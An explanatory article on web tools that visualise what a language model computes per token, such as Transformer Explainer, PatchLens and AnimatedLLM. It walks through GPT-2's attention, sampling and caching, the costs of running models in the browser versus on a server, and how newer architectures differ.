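# Browser tools that show the inside of a language model as it writes

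## What a language model computes for each token

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write a reply by repeatedly running the model, picking a next piece and adding it to the text. The user sees only the reply, but some web pages now show part of the computation behind it. They rely on open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models and record the numbers they compute. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a page that runs a small model in the visitor's browser and draws its parts as a flow diagram. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) turns the internal state of much larger models into a grid of words and lets the visitor alter it.

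Designers of these browser tools disagree about what a newcomer should see, and it is unclear whether visitors who enjoy the picture learn anything true about the model. Both questions depend on what the model computes for each token.

### From a prompt to a probability

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small is the smallest of four models that OpenAI described in 2019. It is weak by present standards, but modern large language models also use its design, the decoder-only transformer, so most of what follows holds for them too.

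Before the model processes text, a separate routine cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges sequences that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. The Mary prompt has fourteen tokens, one for each of its thirteen words and one for its comma. In an example from Cho and colleagues, "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens because "empowers" is split into "em" and "powers". In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, "Colosseum" alone becomes four tokens.

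The model then looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. In GPT-2 small, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers. The model adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a list of 768 numbers to which every later step adds its result. The prompt has fourteen of these streams, one for each token.

Twelve layers follow, each with an attention step and then a feed-forward step. Both steps take a rescaled copy of the current state, compute something from it, and add the result back:

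state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations. Every layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a list of 64 numbers. To update position i, the head computes a score for every position from the first through i. It multiplies the query at i and the key at that position number by number, then adds up the products. It divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64, and applies softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head then mixes the values in those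 proportions, and a fourth matrix converts the mixture back to 768 numbers.

In the Mary sentences, Wang and colleagues found three heads in the later layers that, at the final "to", put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it towards the output.

The feed-forward step processes each position separately. One matrix expands the state into a longer list, a simple non-linear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to 768 numbers. The entries in the longer list are the neurons. Each neuron can be seen as a detector for some pattern in the state. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by how strongly it responds.

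Because every step adds to the residual stream, its state at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that all information passing between layers or positions goes through these streams, which makes them the obvious thing for a tool to record. A layer can also remove information by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, and Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name, so a prediction may not improve at every layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the additive structure as a guarantee that information survives and grows more refined with depth, which seems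 too strong given this evidence.

After the twelfth layer the model rescales the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a logit, a raw score, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the formula is

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

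where the sum in the denominator runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose there are only three candidates, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A lower temperature widens the lead of the favourite but never changes the order.

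Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities (12, 11 and 10 would have given the same result), so researchers often report a gap rather than a probability. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean gap of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one in GPT-2 small. At temperature 1, a gap of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but it received only 49% of the probability on average because thousands of other tokens shared the rest.

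The program then chooses the next token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. On screen, Cho and colleagues show the program dividing the logits by the temperature, then discarding the unlikely candidates, then applying softmax to the rest. A common rule, top-k, keeps a fixed number of candidates, while top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a top-k of 2 leaves two candidates with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. All these steps come after the network has computed the logits, so moving a temperature slider changes the final bar chart but not the activations that led to it, until a different token is added to the text.

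### Layers and generation steps

A pattern on the screen can form in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can build up through the layers while the model processes a fixed text, or along the text as new tokens are added to the end.

Wang and colleagues traced how the model arrives at "Mary" through its layers. At the second "John", certain heads put most of their weight on the first "John" and add a signal that the name is a repeat. At the final "to", heads in later layers use that signal to turn the name-copying heads away from both Johns, so their weight falls mostly on "Mary". All of this information moves across the sentence before the model writes the next word.

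Once the program has chosen "Mary", it appends the token to the text. The model then computes a fifteenth position, again through all twelve layers, to score the candidates for the next token. Each new token adds a position, up to the 1,024 that GPT-2 can process at once, but the number of layers stays the same.

The grid that Lincroft and colleagues use makes the difference easy to see. It has a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Reading a row from left to right follows the computation at one position, and each generation step adds a new row at the bottom. A column halfway across therefore shows every position partway through its computation, although an animation can make it look like an earlier draft of the sentence.

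### Why earlier positions keep their states

In attention, position i uses information only from positions up to and including i. This restriction is called the causal mask. Software enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

Because of the mask, adding a token doesn't change the states at earlier positions, which matters for any live display. Consider "Mary", the second token in the prompt. Its embedding depends only on the token and its position. After the first layer, the state there depends on the embeddings of "When" and "Mary". After each later layer, it depends on the previous layer's states at those same two positions. If the program appends a fifteenth token and runs everything again, the first fourteen positions have the same numbers as before, apart from rounding. The repetition of "John" can therefore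 affect only the states at the second "John" and later positions.

This design choice has a drawback. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a variant in which the model updates the keys of earlier positions with information from later ones, on the grounds that this may make attention scores more accurate. A display of such a model would have to redraw its earlier rows, which a display of GPT-2 never has to do as long as the text fits within the limit.

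The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so a program can store them in a cache instead of computing them again. Hugging Face's *Caching* documentation gives the example of the thousandth token, whose prediction needs information from the 999 before it. Without a cache, the program would recompute all of that information, then do so again for token 1,001. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the key and value of each position in each layer. In the second, it processes one new token at a time and compares that token's query with the stored keys. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows that each new token adds one full row to the bottom of a head's table of attention weights and leaves the rows above unchanged. Lincroft and colleagues describe generation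 as running the model again for each token, which is logically correct, but with a cache each rerun processes only the new position.

For GPT-2 small, the cache holds 18,432 numbers per token (a key and a value in each of twelve layers, each with 768 numbers across all heads). Newer models often store less. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists the main methods: several heads can share one set of keys and values, or the model can store a compressed list of numbers per token and rebuild the keys and values from it.

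The cache doesn't store queries, because the model uses each one only once, and it doesn't store attention weights or residual-stream states. To display any of these, a tool has to record them as the model computes them.

### A prediction at every position

The model performs the final scoring step at all fourteen positions of the prompt. After "When", it has a full set of probabilities for the second token, after "When Mary" it has another set for the third, and so on to the end. This puzzled participants in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran. The first thirteen predictions are for tokens already in the prompt, so a program that only generates new text ignores them. It uses the last prediction because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, only the last position has access to the whole input.

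The extra predictions come from how these models learn. Radford and colleagues write the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it. Training increases that product on real documents, so the model has to predict the token at every position in a training text. The correct token is already in the text, and the mask hides it from the model during the prediction.

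The program ignores the predictions at the thirteen earlier positions, but the last position uses their keys and values in every layer. This is how "Mary" gets from the second position to the output. No later layer uses the state after the twelfth layer, so at the earlier positions that state only produces the ignored prediction. On a grid of words, this column of final predictions tends to be the most readable part, but only its last cell affects what the model writes.

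### How much there is to show

For a text of 20 tokens, each attention head in GPT-2 small has one weight for the first position, two for the second and so on up to 20, for a total of 210. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 such patterns. The residual stream has 13 states at each position, one for the embedding and one after each layer. Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward step typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, which is 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small.

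| Quantity | Calculation for 20 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 144 heads × 210 | 30,240 |
| Residual-stream numbers | 20 positions × 13 states × 768 | 199,680 |
| Neuron activations | 20 positions × 12 layers × 3,072 | 737,280 |
| Logits | 20 positions × 50,257 | 1,005,140 |

That is close to two million numbers for a sentence or two, not counting the queries, keys and values. Larger models produce more. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so 20 tokens produce about 2.7 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

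Any display can therefore show only part of the computation at once. Cho and colleagues show one head in one layer at a time, which is 210 of the 30,240 attention weights, with buttons to page through the others. Lincroft and colleagues' grid fits 8 to 12 layers on a screen, but the largest model it offers has 126, so visitors have to collapse or skip some layers.

Showing a selection of the raw numbers would not be enough, because they mean little to a reader. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of the residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 400th number in the list therefore has no meaning of its own for a colour scale to show. Cho and colleagues accept this and use their coloured strips as symbols that convey the shape of a list of numbers. To convey content, a tool has to translate the numbers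 into something else.

Tools differ in which of four things they show. Some show the architecture, meaning the parts of the model and the route a token's numbers take through them. Others translate intermediate states into words. The simplest method, called the logit lens, applies the final scoring step to an earlier layer. Some tools break the activations down into features, which are directions that respond to a recognisable kind of text, and label each one. Others show the effect of a change by letting the visitor alter a state partway through the computation and compare the outputs.

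## Where the model runs and which model the learner sees

All four kinds of display need activations from a real run of a model, and chat services do not send these to their users. A page can run a model in the visitor's browser, replay a recording of an earlier run, or have a server run the model and return the activations. This choice largely determines how large a model the visitor can inspect and whether they can type their own prompt.

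### Running the model in the browser

Researchers usually build language models in PyTorch, a Python library that web pages cannot easily use. Cho and colleagues therefore took GPT-2 small from NanoGPT, a compact PyTorch implementation, and converted it to ONNX, an open standard for representing machine-learning models. An ONNX file contains the model's parameters and a graph of the operations that turn an input into an output. A program that runs the file returns only the values that the graph lists as outputs, usually the logits and the cached keys and values. To show attention weights or any other intermediate values on a page, the developer has to add them to that list before exporting the file.

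Cho and colleagues split the model file into chunks that the visitor's browser downloads in parallel. The browser then stores the model in IndexedDB, a database built into browsers, so each visitor downloads it only once. They also added five example prompts with stored data, which people on slow connections can use while the model loads.

ONNX Runtime Web, a JavaScript library, carries out the operations in the graph. It can use WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run on the main processor, or WebGPU, an interface to the graphics chip, which does many multiplications at once. Each time the visitor asks for a token, the page splits the text into tokens, runs the graph, reads the listed outputs and redraws the picture.

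Some displays need no intermediate values. In September 2023 the programmer Linus Lee released one such page. The software developer Willison (2023) reports in *Perplexity* that it ran entirely in the browser on a 120 MB version of GPT-2, using the JavaScript library Transformers.js. Willison (2023) had described Lee's earlier video of the tool in *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*. The tool coloured each word by its surprise, or how unlikely it was under the model's predictions. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 1, and 1/1,024 gives 10. The page can get these probabilities from the model's predictions at earlier positions.

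### How much memory a model takes

The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, according to AInauten's *Show HN*, a short notice about another page that draws real GPT-2 activations in 3D.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 4 | 496 MB |
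| GPT-2 small, rounded to 8 bits | 124 million | 1 | 124 MB |
| GPT-OSS-20B, rounded to 4 bits | about 20 billion | 0.5 | about 10 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB |

Lee's 120 MB file works out at about one byte per parameter, so someone had probably rounded the weights. This rounding is called quantization. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, give the usual formula, in which a block of weights shares a scale s and sometimes an offset μ:

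stored value = round((weight − μ) / s)

recovered weight = s × stored value + μ

With a scale s of 0.02 and no offset, the program stores a weight of 0.137 as the integer 7 and recovers it as 0.14. Levine and colleagues list a Llama model with about a billion parameters at 2.48 GB in 16-bit form and 0.81 GB in a mostly 4-bit form.

A display of a quantized (rounded) model shows activations that differ slightly from those of the original. The difference usually won't matter to a beginner, but precision can matter. Levine and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a family of open models, wrote incoherent text on Apple chips when one step of the calculation added up its results in 16-bit numbers, so they switched that step to 32 bits.

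### What browsers can run in late 2026

Several limits used to keep models in browsers small. ONNX Runtime's *Working with Large Models* lists limits of about 2 GB on a single block of data in Chrome, 2 GB on a single ONNX file and 4 GB on WebAssembly memory. V8's *Up to 4GB of memory in WebAssembly* explains that the 4 GB limit comes from WebAssembly's 32-bit addresses, which can refer to only about 4.3 billion bytes.

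Developers can get around these limits by splitting a model across several files. Google Research's *Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser* describes breaking a large file into pieces and streaming each one when the program needs it, which leaves the graphics chip's memory as the main constraint. Levine and colleagues stream weights from disk to the graphics chip through four 1 MB buffers, so WebAssembly memory never holds the full model.

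web.dev's *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers* reports that Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari now support WebGPU, although compatibility data in the source code of Chromium, the project behind Chrome, shows gaps for Firefox on Linux and Android. Speed can also vary widely between browsers that support it. On an Apple M3 computer, Levine and colleagues got about 52 tokens a second from the 0.81 GB Llama model in Chrome and about 1 in Firefox.

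The largest models that run in browsers are far bigger than GPT-2. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking WebGPU* appears in a collection of browser demonstrations that also includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Transformers.js v4 Preview* (2026) reports about 60 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-20B on a high-end Apple M4 machine, but Transformers.js also runs outside browsers, and the announcement doesn't specify whether this test ran in one. Models of one to four billion parameters are more realistic for an ordinary laptop. The largest file Levine and colleagues tested across devices was Gemma4-E2B, at 3.11 GB.

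Phones have much tighter memory limits. Levine and colleagues report that Safari on Apple's mobile devices limits a tab to less than 500 MB. The weights of GPT-2 small, at four bytes each, would nearly fill that space.

A browser that can run a language model cannot necessarily show what happens inside it, because fast software combines the steps of attention into a single operation. Levine and colleagues' version works through the stored keys and values in small blocks and never writes out the full table of attention weights. The new version of Transformers.js also uses specialised combined operators for speed. A developer who wants to draw attention patterns from one of these models may need to export a slower version that keeps the steps separate. A teaching tool could therefore show less than the demonstrations of large models suggest is possible on the same hardware.

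### Replaying a recording

A page can show how a model behaves without running it, by replaying saved results. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents a web application that animates saved runs of five open models: Olmo 3, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-2. Kasner and Dušek chose the prompts by hand and saved the results as JSON, a plain-text data format. Any ordinary web server can host the application. They also publish scripts for recording other models and prompts.

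The visitor picks a prompt and then plays, pauses or steps through an animation. Two views, one simple and one detailed, show text generation. Another pair shows pre-training, where the page compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows in a training text. A recording can show pre-training when a live model cannot, because no visitor could train a model of this kind in a browser. The interface and recorded prompts are available in English, Czech, French, Ukrainian and Chinese, so a teacher can show how tokenization differs between these languages.

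A recording can show only the data that was saved. Kasner and Dušek describe their traces as the full outputs of the model, including the tokens and the probabilities. They don't mention saving attention weights or residual-stream states, so the moving parts in the detailed view may be illustrations rather than measurements. These values would be small enough to save, since the roughly two million numbers that GPT-2 small computes for 20 tokens would take about 8 MB at four bytes each.

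Recordings can also cover a whole collection of texts. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on 45,734 documents containing about 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they saved the average response and the texts that produced the strongest responses. This took about five days on a single A100, a graphics processor built for data centres. Generating a web page for one neuron from the saved data takes 30 to 60 seconds. A visitor can read a finished page immediately but cannot test the neuron on a new sentence.

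### Asking a server

The remaining option is to run the model on a remote machine. Lincroft and colleagues use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs open-weight models for researchers. A researcher normally writes a short program that specifies a prompt, the activations to read and any changes to make to them. The software turns the program into a list of operations and sends them to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns the results. PatchLens, the tool that lets visitors alter a model's state, gives this process a graphical interface so that they don't have to write code.

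Sending the operations to the model can avoid transferring a large amount of raw data. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Translating every layer's state at ten positions into scores for the whole vocabulary produces about 100 million numbers, or 200 MB at two bytes each. A grid of words shows only the top few tokens in each of its 800 cells, so the server can send just those.

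NDIF lets visitors to PatchLens choose any model from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, in base and chat versions. Neuronpedia, which Gerstner and Schütze describe as a large platform for exploring features, also runs models on servers so that visitors can test its features on their own text.

### What each option costs

| | Model in the browser | Recording | Model on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
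| Model size | A few billion parameters on an ordinary laptop | Any model the author could run once | Up to 405 billion parameters on NDIF |
| Visitor's own prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delay | Long first download, short waits afterwards | Very short | Network trip and possible queue on every run |
| Cost to the operator | File hosting | One run per prompt, then file hosting | Powerful hardware for as long as the tool is open |
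| Privacy | Prompt can stay on the device | No prompt to send | Prompt goes to the server |
| Lifespan | While the files are online and browsers can run them | While the files are online | While someone maintains the server and model |

The main drawback of running a model in the browser is the download time. At 50 megabits a second, Lee's 120 MB file takes about 19 seconds, GPT-2 small (at four bytes per parameter) about 80 seconds, and the 3.11 GB Gemma file more than eight minutes. But the model then runs on visitors' own computers. Cho and colleagues report more than 490,000 users, and the team did not have to pay for processors to run their prompts.

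If the model runs on a server, the visitor doesn't need a powerful device, but someone has to pay for the hardware, and the tool stops working if the funding ends. Cho and colleagues mention TransforLearn, a teaching tool for translation models that needs a server and that nobody has put online. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that not every project can depend on a remote server.

Lincroft and colleagues argue that in a browser, the larger the model, the less control the visitor can have over it. This is still true of the models they use, such as Llama-3.1-70B, which would take 35 GB even at four bits per parameter. The tradeoff no longer applies to models with a few billion parameters, so a developer who wants visitors to type their own prompts is not restricted to GPT-2. A recording suits a lecture or school lesson, where the teacher knows in advance which sentence to show.

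### The case for GPT-2

Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because people recognise it, it runs quickly, and its architecture resembles that of more advanced models "such as GPT-4 or later". Outsiders cannot check the comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published its architecture. The claim mostly holds for open models. Llama and Qwen models share GPT-2's basic sequence of steps from tokens to logits, so a learner who understands those steps in GPT-2 can recognise them in these models.

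GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers, which fit on one screen. Researchers have studied it for years, so a teacher can demonstrate many known results, such as the work of Wang and colleagues on the Mary sentences. Both advantages hold regardless of what browsers can run, but speed is a much weaker reason to choose GPT-2 small now that newer models of a similar file size run in browsers too.

### Changes inside the network

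Newer models lack some of the parts that learners see in GPT-2. For example, the embedding view in *Transformer Explainer* shows how GPT-2 adds position information to each token's embedding. Most current open models use rotary position embeddings instead, which Levine and colleagues list among the important operations their software must support.

A model with rotary positions encodes position inside each attention head instead of adding it to the embedding. The head groups the entries of every query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the tokens. For example, if a query arrow and a key arrow both start at (1, 0) and turn by 0.1 radians per position, their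 product is cos(0.3), or about 0.96, both at positions 5 and 2 and at positions 105 and 102. A display of a current model would have to show position inside the attention step, where a learner who knows only GPT-2's embedding view would have no reason to look for it.

The neurons have changed too, and here a method that works on GPT-2 can mislead. In GPT-2 a neuron computes one number from the state and passes it through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into something close to zero. A tool can therefore describe the neuron by collecting the texts that produce its largest positive values. Llama and OLMo models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers, a gate value g and an input value u, and respond with

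response = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

As in GPT-2, this response scales what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Both g and u can be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Gate g | Input u | Swish(g) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |

The response is positive when both values are positive or both are negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the response tends to be small when both are negative. A list of the largest positive responses will therefore mostly contain cases where both were positive.

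Gerstner and Schütze show what such a list can miss. They examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output pushes the model towards the word "again". When the neuron's gate and input values were both positive, its response reached 3.48, but the texts had no clear pattern. One of the strongest responses came at "door", before "often", and another in the middle of "volcanoes body". When both values were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time, the response never exceeded 1.58, but in the strongest examples "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word, as after "once". In 67.7% of cases, the gate was positive and the input negative, so the neuron pushed against "again". The strongest of those responses, which reached −5.12, often came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

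A tool that looked only for high positive values would have labelled this neuron meaningless. This is one neuron, chosen because its weights looked interesting, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. But it does show that a developer moving a neuron display from GPT-2 to a newer model needs to record the signs of both values.

Mixture-of-experts models differ further from GPT-2's diagram. GPT-2 passes every token through the same feed-forward network in a given layer, whereas these models have many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Two neighbouring tokens may take different routes, and the choice of route would be one of the first things to draw. PyImageSearch's *Running Gemma 4 in the Browser with Transformers.js and WebGPU* (2026) lists this routing among the features of the Gemma 4 family, and GPT-OSS-20B also uses it.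 Gerstner and Schütze note that their tool cannot directly handle mixture-of-experts models. Two of the ten models that Levine and colleagues tested are hybrids that replace attention in some layers with another mechanism, so those layers have no attention weights to display.

### Changes around the network

A visitor who has used ChatGPT will also notice that GPT-2 doesn't answer questions. It is a base model, and may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers make chat assistants by training a base model further on conversations and on judgements of its replies, which changes the parameters but not the sequence of operations. A diagram of GPT-2's parts would still fit an assistant trained from it, although the output probabilities would be quite different.

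An assistant also receives much more text than the user types. The application puts the developer's system prompt before the conversation, adds earlier messages, and inserts markers between speakers. If the assistant searches the web, the application runs the search and adds the results. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. A page that shows the path from a fourteen-token prompt to the next word therefore leaves out most of the input that shapes a real reply. Many such inputs would also exceed GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens.

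Lincroft and colleagues found that a larger model closes only part of this gap. Their server can run the chat version of Llama-3.1-405B but doesn't supply the memory and tools of a commercial assistant, so PatchLens opens with a notice that the model will behave differently from ChatGPT or Claude.

Many current assistants write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A single attention head computes 210 weights for a text of 20 tokens, but about 12.5 million for a text of 5,000. Browsers can already run a small reasoning model, such as the one with 1.2 billion parameters in Hugging Face's collection. But a flow diagram designed for one short sentence gives visitors no way to find the part of the reasoning that mattered.

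GPT-2 is therefore a reasonable choice for teaching how a model gets from a short text to the next token, as long as learners are warned that newer models handle positions differently. It is a poor choice for teaching how neurons work in current models, or why an assistant gave a particular answer. A developer who wants to avoid some of these problems could use a small recent model. Levine and colleagues list quantized versions of Gemma3-270M at 0.25 GB and Qwen3-0.6B at 0.40 GB, both smaller than GPT-2 small stored at four bytes per parameter. Both have rotary positions and gated neurons, and their developers offer chat-trained versions. Whoever builds the tool would still have to export the model so that it outputs its intermediate values, and redesign the parts of the display that assume GPT-2.

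## The case for showing the architecture

People who know language models only through a chat window can easily come to see them as magic. Cho and colleagues argue that beginners should therefore start with the model's parts and the order in which they work. The first thing to learn is that a model writes by following the same sequence of operations whatever the prompt.

In a 2025 paper, Cho and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary teacher, Professor Rousseau, who has more than 300 students in a course on language processing. Some of them think of the transformer as "magic", and the common description of temperature as a "creativity" control doesn't help. She asks them to type different prompts and watch the same steps run each time. Then she has them move the temperature slider to see that it only changes the probabilities of the next token.

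Their 2026 paper also compares the tool with displays made for researchers, including those that translate intermediate states into words. Those displays require a background in machine learning, which the architecture view is meant to provide. It seems right to show the architecture first, since someone who doesn't know what a layer is will learn little from a picture of what one contains.

The argument about creativity is weaker. A slider that divides the logits by a number clearly adds no creativity. But the logits depend on the trained weights, and the steps that produce them would look equally mechanical whether the model wrote good poems or nonsense.

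The approach has attracted many users. Cho and colleagues reported 125,000 users of *Transformer Explainer* in their April 2025 paper and more than 490,000 in their April 2026 paper. These figures don't measure what users learned, which the team tested separately in a trial.

### Following a prompt through *Transformer Explainer*

A visitor types a prompt, such as "Data visualization empowers", and clicks a button to generate the next token. Bands of colour show the prompt's four tokens moving from left to right through the embedding, attention and feed-forward steps to a list of candidates for the next token. Once the animation reaches the list, the page adds the chosen token to the prompt, and the visitor can click again.

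The bands come from the Sankey diagram, a chart often used for flows of energy or money, in which a wider band usually means a larger quantity. Here the width shows how many numbers a token's list contains, so a band widens in the feed-forward step, where the list grows from 768 numbers to 3,072. A visitor used to Sankey diagrams could mistake a wide band for an important token.

Colours mark the role of each part. The starting embeddings are grey because the model has not yet transformed them. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the attention weights that come from combining them are purple.

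The page opens one layer at a time and shows the others as fading bands. When the visitor moves to another layer, the current one folds up while the next unfolds. The heads in a layer look like a stack of cards.

The first release showed only the first attention head of the first layer. Three instructors who had taught machine learning, two of whom had co-written the paper, said that multiple heads and layers stayed abstract for users who couldn't look through them. The team then added the navigation buttons.

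More detail appears only on request. Clicking a band between two lists of numbers opens an animation of the matrix multiplication that turns one into the other. Pointing at a number in the result highlights the inputs that produced it. A magnifying glass marks the components that expand into a step-by-step view, and a text card guides visitors who don't know where to click.

### Computing one row of attention weights

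The expanded view of attention follows the standard formula, which the web tutorial *Understanding LLMs* writes without a mask. With the causal mask M included, it is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ is a square table of scores, where the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j (their entries multiplied pair by pair and added up). Each key has d entries (64 in GPT-2 small). M is minus infinity where the key's token comes after the query's, and zero everywhere else.

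This example uses invented numbers and the first three tokens of the Mary prompt, "When Mary and". Each query and key has only four numbers, so √d is 2. If the query at "and" is (1, 2, 0, 1), its row is calculated as follows.

| | "When" | "Mary" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Dot product with the query | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
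| Exponential | 1.65 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Attention weight | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The exponentials add up to 11.76, and dividing each one by this total gives the weights. The head then uses the weights to mix the values. If the first entries of the three values are 2, 5 and 1, the first entry of the mixture is 0.14 × 2 + 0.63 × 5 + 0.23 × 1, or about 3.65.

Without the division by 2, the weights would have been 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. The scaling keeps one large score from taking nearly all the weight. This matters more in a real model, where each score is a sum of 64 products and can grow much larger.

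The mask has no effect on this row because no token comes after "and". Suppose the scaled scores in the row for "Mary" are 1, 0 and 2. The third score is for "and", which comes after "Mary", so the mask changes it to minus infinity and the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Without the mask, the weight on "and" would be 0.67.

*Transformer Explainer* animates these operations in three stages: the dot products, then scaling and masking, then softmax. It keeps the earlier tables on the screen so that visitors can compare them, and it shows the value of any cell they point at. The last stage also includes dropout, a training technique that sets some weights to zero at random. Beginners can ignore it because programs normally switch it off when a model generates text.

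The view shows how the model calculates a weight of 0.63, but it can't show why the query at "and" matches the key at "Mary", because that depends on matrices the model learned in training.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p on the screen

The probability view lists the candidate tokens with the most likely at the top. From left to right, its columns show each token's logit, the temperature and filter steps, and the final probability. Pointing at a number opens a card with the equation for that token. The visitor sets the temperature with one slider, chooses a top-k or top-p filter, and sets the filter's value with another slider.

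Seeing these controls together is useful because they interact. In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. With top-p set to 0.4, a value that Cho and colleagues use in their illustration, only the first candidate remains, because its probability alone exceeds 0.4. At temperature 2 the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and again only the first remains. A learner who expected a higher temperature to make the model more creative would see that here it doesn't affect which token the program picks.

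The left-to-right layout simplifies how top-p works. Top-p depends on the probabilities, so the program has to compute them before it can discard any candidates, then recompute them for those that remain.

According to Cho and colleagues, users can see that the next token is chosen by "probabilistic algorithms", not randomly or through magic. They are right to rule out magic, but ruling out randomness is misleading, because the program does draw the token at random unless only one candidate is left. A teacher should explain that the model computes the odds by fixed rules and that the program then picks among the candidates by chance.

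### Every number in a tiny model

The software engineer Brendan Bycroft took almost the opposite approach in LLM Visualization, a web page that covers the algorithm "down to every add & multiply". In a short note from December 2023, also titled *LLM Visualization*, Willison welcomed it as a step-through version of the usual confusing diagram.

The page draws a whole model in 3D as blocks of small cells, with one number per cell. Blue cells are trained weights and green cells are values computed from the input. The page can show the whole model because nano-gpt has only about 85,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has roughly 1,500 times as many. In nano-gpt, each token has a list of 48 numbers, and each layer has three heads that work with 16 numbers each. Computing one entry of a query takes 48 multiplications, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

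The model's only task is to sort six letters, and its vocabulary has just three tokens, A, B and C. *LLM大模型可视化*, a Chinese web page that reproduces the English walkthrough, gives the input C B A B B C, which the model should turn into ABBBCC.

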